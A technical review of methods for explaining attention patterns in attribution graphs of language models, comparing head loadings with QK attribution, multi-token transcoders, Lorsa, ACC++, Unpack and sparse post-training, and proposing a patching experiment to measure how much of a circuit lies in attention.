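Transplanting attention patterns between two prompts is a more direct test, but the prompts must have matching token positions. Replacing a head's query avoids this restriction. If the keys and values stay the same, a new query can change the head's output only through its attention pattern.

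Sharma and colleagues made Llama-70B pick a different item from a list by transplanting queries in a small set of attention heads. Changing where these heads attended was usually enough to change the answer, so the experiments are good evidence about attention patterns in a language model.

The 86.3% figure is a success rate across prompts, not the share of a logit difference on each prompt. The task also consists almost entirely of selecting an item. The same heads' queries hardly ever worked for rhymes, so even for one set of heads, the result depends heavily on what the model has to select.

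Image models provide evidence that attention patterns alone can carry a lot of useful information. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian et al., 2024) used the attention patterns of a pretrained image model to guide a new model that learned everything else from scratch. The new model performed about as well as one that started from all the pretrained weights.

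This suggests that much of the benefit of pretraining in these models can pass through the attention patterns. It doesn't show how much of a circuit lies in those patterns, because the new model trained its own values and MLP layers to work with them. A finished language model has no chance to adapt to transplanted patterns. The pretrained model also used its own features to compute the patterns, so they can carry the results of computation elsewhere in the network.

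### Why graph scores do not measure the gap

Researchers often judge attribution graphs by two scores from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness and replacement. Both range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less of the graph depends on error nodes.

Token embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges. If you trace all the influence on an output back through the graph, it must therefore end at one or the other. Write $I_{emb}$ for the influence that ends at embeddings and $I_{err}$ for the influence that ends at error nodes. The replacement score is

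$$R = \frac{I_{emb}}{I_{emb} + I_{err}} .$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If $\epsilon_v$ is the share of node $v$'s incoming influence that comes from error nodes, and $w_v$ is the node's own influence on the output, rescaled so that the weights sum to one, then

$$C = \sum_v w_v\,(1 - \epsilon_v).$$

Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from a feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 90% of its input from a token embedding and 10% from another error node. The completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, because it counts only influence that avoids errors at both steps.

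Attention affects these scores only through the fixed weights that multiply the edges, so leaving an attention pattern unexplained does not lower them. The two-layer models in which Elhage and colleagues discovered induction are an extreme case. Because these models have no MLP layers, they have no transcoder errors, and a frozen graph of "Aunt Sally" in such a model would score 1 on both measures without explaining why the model chose "Sally".

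*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the replacement and completeness scores to evaluate a new way of training cross-layer transcoders, which lets the number of active features vary between layers. On 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, the new method scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a version with the same number of active features in every layer. This is good evidence that the new method's graphs depend less on error nodes, but not that they explain more about attention.

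The choice of test prompts also matters. Zhuo and colleagues excluded any prompt in which the correct next token had already appeared, as part of a filter against trivial predictions. That rules out "Aunt Sally" and would rule out the multiple-choice question, whose answer letter appears among the options. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) likewise used 30 prompts whose target tokens were rare and not repeated. Such prompts leave out plain copying, where the choice of which token to attend to is most likely to determine the output.

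A replacement score can be misleading even about MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a simpler substitute that keeps only an MLP layer's most active neurons. At typical levels of sparsity, the openly available Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores. But when the researchers put each substitute into Gemma 3 4B, the neurons changed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, once the researchers had trained a small linear correction. Since the score can conflict with a behavioural test even for MLP layers, which it was designed to measure, it is a poor guide to attention patterns, which it ignores.

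### An experiment that would give a percentage

Any percentage for the share of a circuit that lies in the attention pattern would need a stated model, task and contrast. For example, one could give Gemma-2-2B, which circuit-tracer supports, the text "Ann has the pen. Bob has the cup." and ask who has the cup in one prompt and who has the pen in the other. The two prompts have matching token positions, and both possible answers appear in the text.

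Let the metric be the logit for "Bob" minus the logit for "Ann". The researcher runs each question twice, once with its own attention patterns in every head and once with the patterns recorded from the other question. The numbers below are invented:

| | Question about the cup | Question about the pen |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from the cup question | +4 | +2 |
| Patterns from the pen question | −3 | −4 |

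Changing both the question and the patterns moves the metric by 8, from +4 to −4. Changing only the patterns, with the question still about the cup, moves it by 7, or 88% of the total. If the question has already changed to the pen, changing the patterns moves it by 6, or 75%. The result for this pair would be 75–88%. A range is better than a single figure because the effects of the two changes overlap and the order of the changes is arbitrary.

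The researcher would average over a few hundred such pairs, using only those where the model answers both questions correctly. The names, objects and order of the owners should vary so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. As a control, the researcher could transplant patterns between prompts with different names and objects but the same correct position. If the transplant itself often disrupted the model's answers, the percentage would be hard to trust.

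A figure of 80%, if reliable, would mean that most of the difference between the answers passes through attention patterns that a frozen graph treats as fixed. It would not mean that QK circuits did 80% of the computation. MLP layers help produce the queries and keys, so the recorded patterns partly result from MLP computation.

A second stage could show which features the graph misjudges. For each feature $f$ in the graph, and for a random sample of those that pruning removed, the researcher would measure the effect of removing it with attention patterns fixed, $\Delta_f^{fix}$, and with patterns recomputed, $\Delta_f^{free}$. The gap could then be summarised as

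$$G = \frac{\sum_f \left|\Delta_f^{free} - \Delta_f^{fix}\right|}{\sum_f \left(\left|\Delta_f^{free}\right| + \left|\Delta_f^{fix}\right|\right)} .$$

$G$ is 0 if every effect is the same with frozen and free attention. It is 1 if every effect either appears in only one of these settings or has opposite signs in the two. Normalization must work the same way in both settings, or $G$ would also include the effects of normalization. A small $\Delta_f^{free}$ would need a further run in which only selected heads recompute their patterns, because other heads can compensate.

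The two-hop question about the capital of the state containing Dallas would make a useful comparison. The contrast prompt would replace Dallas with Oakland, and the metric would be the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". Since each prompt mentions only one city, transplanting patterns should hardly change the answer. If the percentage were nearly as high as for Ann and Bob, either the transplant would be disrupting the model or attention would matter more to two-hop recall than the published graph suggests.

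## Extending graphs to explain attention

Knowing how much of a circuit lies in the attention pattern would not tell you which features produced the pattern. To add this information to a graph, researchers have either explained the model's own attention heads or trained simpler components to replace them. Kamath and colleagues modified the original graphs most directly, by recording which heads carried each edge and then explaining those heads' attention scores.

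### Head loadings

Their graphs use features of the residual stream, with a separate dictionary for each layer, and draw edges only between adjacent layers. An edge is the sum of what passes straight along the stream, what goes through the MLP layer and what the attention heads carry. For a source feature at position $p_s$ and a target feature at position $p_t$, the attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{p_t p_s} .$$

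Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions in the stream, $W_O^h W_V^h$ is the OV matrix of head $h$, and $A^h_{p_t p_s}$ is the head's attention weight on the source's position. Each head's term is its head loading on that edge.

Suppose the source is a "Sally" feature with an activation of 2 and the target is a "say Sally" feature with an activation of 1. One head's OV matrix connects their directions with a strength of 2, and the head gives "Sally" 0.8 of its attention, so its loading is $2 \times 1 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 3.2$. A second head's OV matrix connects them with a strength of 4, but the head gives "Sally" only 0.1 of its attention, so its loading is $2 \times 1 \times 4 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. The first head carries 80% of the attention part of the edge.

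A researcher can then explain the edge as follows:

1. Rank the heads by their loadings on the edge.
2. Take the scores of the highest-ranked heads for those two positions, and use QK attribution to find the feature pairs that contributed most.
3. Edit those features in the queries or keys of the same heads, and check whether the attention and the answer change as predicted.

The loadings alone don't explain attention, because the formula treats each attention weight as a constant. Someone who looks only at the largest loadings can also miss heads that could have changed the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku judges that a banana is yellow, the discordance heads attend little to "banana", so their loadings on edges from it should be small, even though these heads could have reversed the answer. Kamath and colleagues noticed these heads by comparing the prompt with the one about a red banana.

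### Paths through several heads

The original graphs can't easily provide head loadings because their edges can skip many layers. If a model has 10 heads per layer and two features are three layers apart, a signal that uses one head in each layer can take $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ paths. If the features are ten layers apart, there are 10 billion such paths.

Cross-layer transcoders let one feature represent a signal that several MLP layers amplify, but the signal can still pass through several attention heads in sequence between that feature and the next.

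Features at every layer break these chains into single steps. In the three-layer example, each step has 10 head loadings, so a chain with one feature per layer needs 30 numbers instead of 1,000. The longer routes still appear as chains of nodes, and a reader can examine each link separately.

Kamath and colleagues tried three kinds of feature for this purpose: those from a sparse substitute for each attention layer, those from sparse autoencoders trained on the attention layers' outputs, and those from sparse autoencoders trained on the whole residual stream. They chose the residual stream because the other two options accumulate errors from layer to layer, so error nodes dominated the graphs.

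### What features at every layer cost

This choice makes the graphs worse at explaining MLP layers. In a transcoder graph, a signal reaches an MLP feature through one linear edge, sets the feature's activation, and leaves through another linear edge. In the repaired graph, the signal passes through the real MLP layer inside a single edge, and the size of that edge comes from a gradient.

To illustrate the problem with a single neuron, suppose it outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and a feature supplies an input of 2. The output is 1 and the slope is 1, so the feature's gradient-based attribution is 2, although removing the feature would lower the output by only 1. Now suppose that, on another prompt, a second feature subtracts 1.5 from the input. The neuron is then inactive and its slope is zero, so the first feature's attribution is also zero. Kamath and colleagues warn that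 edges through MLP layers may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt in question.

Because the repaired graph doesn't simply add information to the old one, the original kind of graph is probably still the better tool for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, where the model has to recall facts and the prompt names only one city.

### Multi-token transcoders

Kamath and colleagues tried several substitutes for an attention layer, including the multi-token transcoder, which Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*, a set of informal notes from Anthropic. An encoder computes feature activations at each token. Each feature has a fixed weight for each of the layer's heads, and these weights combine the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for that feature. The combined pattern moves the activation to later tokens, where a decoder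 writes the result.

For example, if a feature has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads, and those heads give "Sally" 0.8 and 0.4 of their attention, the feature's weight on "Sally" is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.68$. The feature's head weights are the same on every prompt, unlike a head loading on an edge, which depends on the prompt.

Jermyn and colleagues trained 100,000 of these features on an 18-layer model. Many had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code broke its pattern. Features for induction relied mainly on known induction heads.

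When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features looked less coherent. This is moderate evidence for attention superposition, in which several heads together produce one behaviour and each head contributes to several.

Because the features inherit the heads' attention patterns, they can show what information moved and which heads moved it, but not why the heads attended where they did. Autoencoders trained on attention outputs have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues combined these autoencoders with cross-layer transcoders. This tied each attention step to a particular layer, but the extra features were often easy to guess from the existing graph.

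They also began work on QK diagonalization, a method that does address the pattern. It trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and each query feature interacts only with its paired key feature. The pairs' contributions add up to attention scores, the softmax turns these into attention weights, and training pushes the weights towards the head's real pattern. The notes describe this as work in progress.

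### Low-rank sparse attention

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to replace a whole attention layer with many simple heads, but could not resolve difficulties in training them. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduces Lorsa, a similar method that trains successfully. The replacement heads are trained to reproduce the attention layer's output. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only the 64 most active write to the residual stream at any token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active at any token.

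Each replacement head reads one direction of the residual stream and writes one direction, so a graph can treat it as a node much like a feature. These heads can be very specific. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, three of them bring information about the first number in "36+62=" to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

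The QK side is less neatly separated. Replacement heads share query and key weights in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, so an explanation of one head's attention pattern also applies to the rest of its group. The heads in a group sometimes have no clear connection in meaning. The researchers wanted simpler QK circuits, but performance dropped when they reduced the number of dimensions. This fits what Kamath and colleagues found for "Aunt Mary Sue", where one score combined at least two separate matches.

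In an automated test, Lorsa's replacement heads were about as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders. Of the 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in 6, lower in 3, and tied in 15.

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders for the MLP layers. The group calls the result a complete replacement model and introduced it on 12 February 2026, according to the package's PyPI page. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate attribution graphs with Lorsa heads for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. The heads appear as triangles among the round transcoder nodes.

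When a user selects a triangle, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in query-key pairs. A feature's individual figure is the sum of its contributions across pairs, which is useful when it has many partners. For example, if a query feature contributes 2, 1 and −1 through three key features, its total is 2.

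In principle, these graphs avoid both difficulties of the original ones. Nodes at each attention layer prevent long chains of heads, and the MLP layers still use transcoders, so their effects stay linear. But the design is close to the one Kamath and colleagues abandoned because its errors accumulated. Lin and colleagues give no error figures, so their announcement doesn't show whether Lorsa has solved that problem.

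### Attention-causal communication

Attention can also be explained without training any features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents ACC, a method that looks for a small set of low-dimensional signals without which a head would not have attended to a particular token. A signal is what an earlier component, such as a head or an MLP layer, wrote along a few directions that the later head's QK matrix is sensitive to. ACC needs only one forward pass of the model.

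ACC++, the improved version by Franco and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Pick a head and the pair of tokens to explain.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into what each earlier component wrote.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions that the head's QK matrix reads, and treat every combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

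The removed candidates are the signals in the trace. The researchers then repeat the procedure on the heads that sent those signals, working backward from the components that directly raise the answer's logit.

A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has about 118 earlier components to read from and 64 directions, which gives roughly 7,500 candidates for each token of the pair. Testing every combination would be impossible, so ACC++ ranks the candidates with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient in small steps between a baseline and the actual input. This avoids relying on the slope at a saturated endpoint. In the two-token example, "Sally" has a score of 3 and the other token has a score of 1. Multiplying the slope at Sally's score by 3 gives an estimate that the score adds 0.31 to its attention weight. Adding up the slope from 0 to 3 gives the correct answer, 0.61.

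Suppose the score of 3 comes from three signals that contribute 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Removing the largest lowers the weight on "Sally" from 0.88 to 0.62, and removing the next lowers it to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the trace would contain those two signals and omit the third. The trace therefore shows what it would take to stop the head from attending to "Sally", but it is not a full list of contributions.

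Attributing the attention weight instead of the score also accounts for competition between tokens. A query signal that lowers the other token's score without changing the score for "Sally" gets credit, because it raises the weight on "Sally". It is less clear whether a trace would include a signal written at the other token, since Franco and colleagues describe key-side edges as coming from components that write at the attended token.

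The original ACC used a linear stand-in for the softmax, which brought in many unnecessary components. On the indirect-object task, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 7,086 edges to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. When Franco and colleagues removed selected signals from the models, this often had a measurable effect on the task but hardly changed the residual stream. ACC++ also handles rotary encoding by applying the rotations to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single QK matrix to decompose. Merullo and colleagues could not apply their method to queries and keys in models with rotary encoding because they had no such matrix to work with.

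The signals can be hard to interpret. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the text where it was strongest, then tested whether the description fitted that text better than random text. The descriptions passed this weak test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

Part of the difficulty may be the use of singular vectors as directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives evidence that they tend to match the features a head uses, provided the model represents features linearly. But singular vectors are at right angles to one another, and a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 left and 64 right singular vectors with nonzero singular values. If the head uses more than 64 features on either side, some singular vectors must mix several features.

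### Unpack

Unpack, the method Chen and colleagues used to retrace the indirect-object circuit, also needs only one forward pass. It starts with a component's contribution to the answer and divides the credit among the tokens the component drew on. It then passes each share back to the earlier components that contributed to the queries, keys and values, until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

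Tracing all three inputs made a large difference in GPT-2 small. In Chen and colleagues' preferred version, the indirect object ("Mary") was the most important token on 97% of prompts, compared with 21% when they traced only the keys.

Credit for "Mary" may just reflect copying, so they also traced the preference for the wrong answer, "John". The first "John" got about 22% of the credit and the second only 7%. In control sentences without a repeated name, the name in the second position got about 24% when they traced the preference for that name. So the attribution seems to reflect the suppression that the repeated name triggers, which a frozen graph would largely miss.

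Unpack gives a third of the credit at each head to the query, a third to the key and a third to the value. This split is a convention that no measurement could show to be right, because the effects of the three inputs overlap. Paths also multiply with depth, so MLP layers and early heads can build up large scores simply because many paths pass through them. Chen and colleagues tested Unpack only on the indirect-object task, where they used knockouts to check that the scores for individual links predict causal effects.

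### Sparse post-training

If an edge involves too many heads to explain, another option is to retrain the model to use fewer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* gives every pair of query and key positions a gate that either lets information through or blocks it. Training reduces the number of open gates while keeping the model's loss close to its original level. In GPT-2, 0.22% of the gates stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open.

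To find a head's share of an edge, the researchers recompute the edge with that head blocked and take the difference. This avoids listing every path, but the shares don't add up to the edge. If a signal worth 3 passes through one head and then another, blocking either head removes all of it, so each head gets a share of 3.

This takes several hours per graph in ordinary GPT-2 but only several minutes in the sparse version, because a closed gate has no effect to measure. The sparse graphs have 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs but only 3.4 times fewer heads, which suggests that much of the simplification comes from heads attending to fewer tokens.

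On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. The researchers could then examine which features influenced those heads' queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed text, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". They say this agrees with the result for "petit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in Haiku the "opposite" features acted through the query. Both accounts could be right because the models differ.

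The main drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads where the original needed 61, so someone who understands those 9 still knows little about the other heads the original relied on. This doesn't matter to someone who plans to deploy the sparse model.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it explains about attention | Rotary encoding | Several heads behind one effect | Interventions | Model described |
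|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head loadings with QK attribution | Scores | Possible, but features don't encode distance | Gives each head's share | Edits to queries and keys | Original |
| Multi-token transcoders | Neither scores nor softmax | Inherited with the patterns | Fixed mix of heads per feature | None reported | Substitute that uses the original patterns |
| Lorsa and complete replacement models | Scores of the replacement heads | Trained on models that use it | Merges them into one unit | Removal of replacement heads | Substitute |
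| ACC++ | Weights after the softmax | Built into the method | Traces each head separately | Removal of signals | Original |
| Unpack | Scores | Tested on models that use it | Traces each head separately | Knockouts of components | Original |
| Sparse post-training | Influences on queries and keys | Graphs only for GPT-2, which doesn't use it | Leaves fewer heads to explain | Patching of heads and their connections | Retrained |

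ACC++ comes closest to explaining why the other tokens received less attention, but its nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, and many of its signals have no clear meaning. QK attribution has more meaningful units but ranks them by their effect on an attention score, so a reader has to look for the decisive negative terms by hand. The two methods should be compatible, since one could rank the feature pairs from QK attribution by how much removing each would change the attention weight.

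### Repairing graphs or replacing attention layers

The best argument for repairing the graphs is that they would then explain the heads the model actually uses. QK attribution splits a head's actual attention score into contributions from features, and the error terms capture anything the features miss. Researchers can test the result in the same heads. Kamath and colleagues did this for the "Aunt Sally", World War II and banana examples, and the answers changed as predicted. None of the other methods has comparable evidence that particular features made a model select one token over another.

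The best argument for replacing attention layers is that heads may be the wrong units to explain. Kamath and colleagues had to edit about 3–10% of all Haiku's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". If dozens of heads share a behaviour, explaining each head's score repeats the same work, and each score also contains terms that serve other behaviours. A unit that gathered the behaviour from all those heads would need only one explanation. The poor results of single-head features in multi-token transcoders also suggest that heads are the wrong units, as does the finding that about a quarter of Lorsa's replacement heads correspond to more than one original head.

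However, a replacement could reproduce an attention layer's output through a different mechanism. Suppose a text mentions "Sally" twice, and both mentions would add the same information to the residual stream. The original head attends to the first because it follows "Aunt", while the replacement head attends to the second because it is more recent. Their outputs are identical, so training wouldn't correct the replacement, and its QK features would wrongly explain the original head's attention. This is a particular risk for Lorsa, whose researchers found that its QK circuits don't simply copy the original ones. Multi-token transcoders avoid the problem by keeping the original attention patterns, but this also means they can't explain those patterns.

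This can be tested by taking the features that a complete replacement graph identifies as the cause of an attention choice, editing them in the queries or keys of the original heads, and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it usually did, replacement graphs would be the more practical choice, since they explain every node without a search through individual heads. Until someone reports such a test, QK attribution in the original heads is the safer basis for a claim about why a model attended to a token, and a replacement graph is better used to suggest which features to test.
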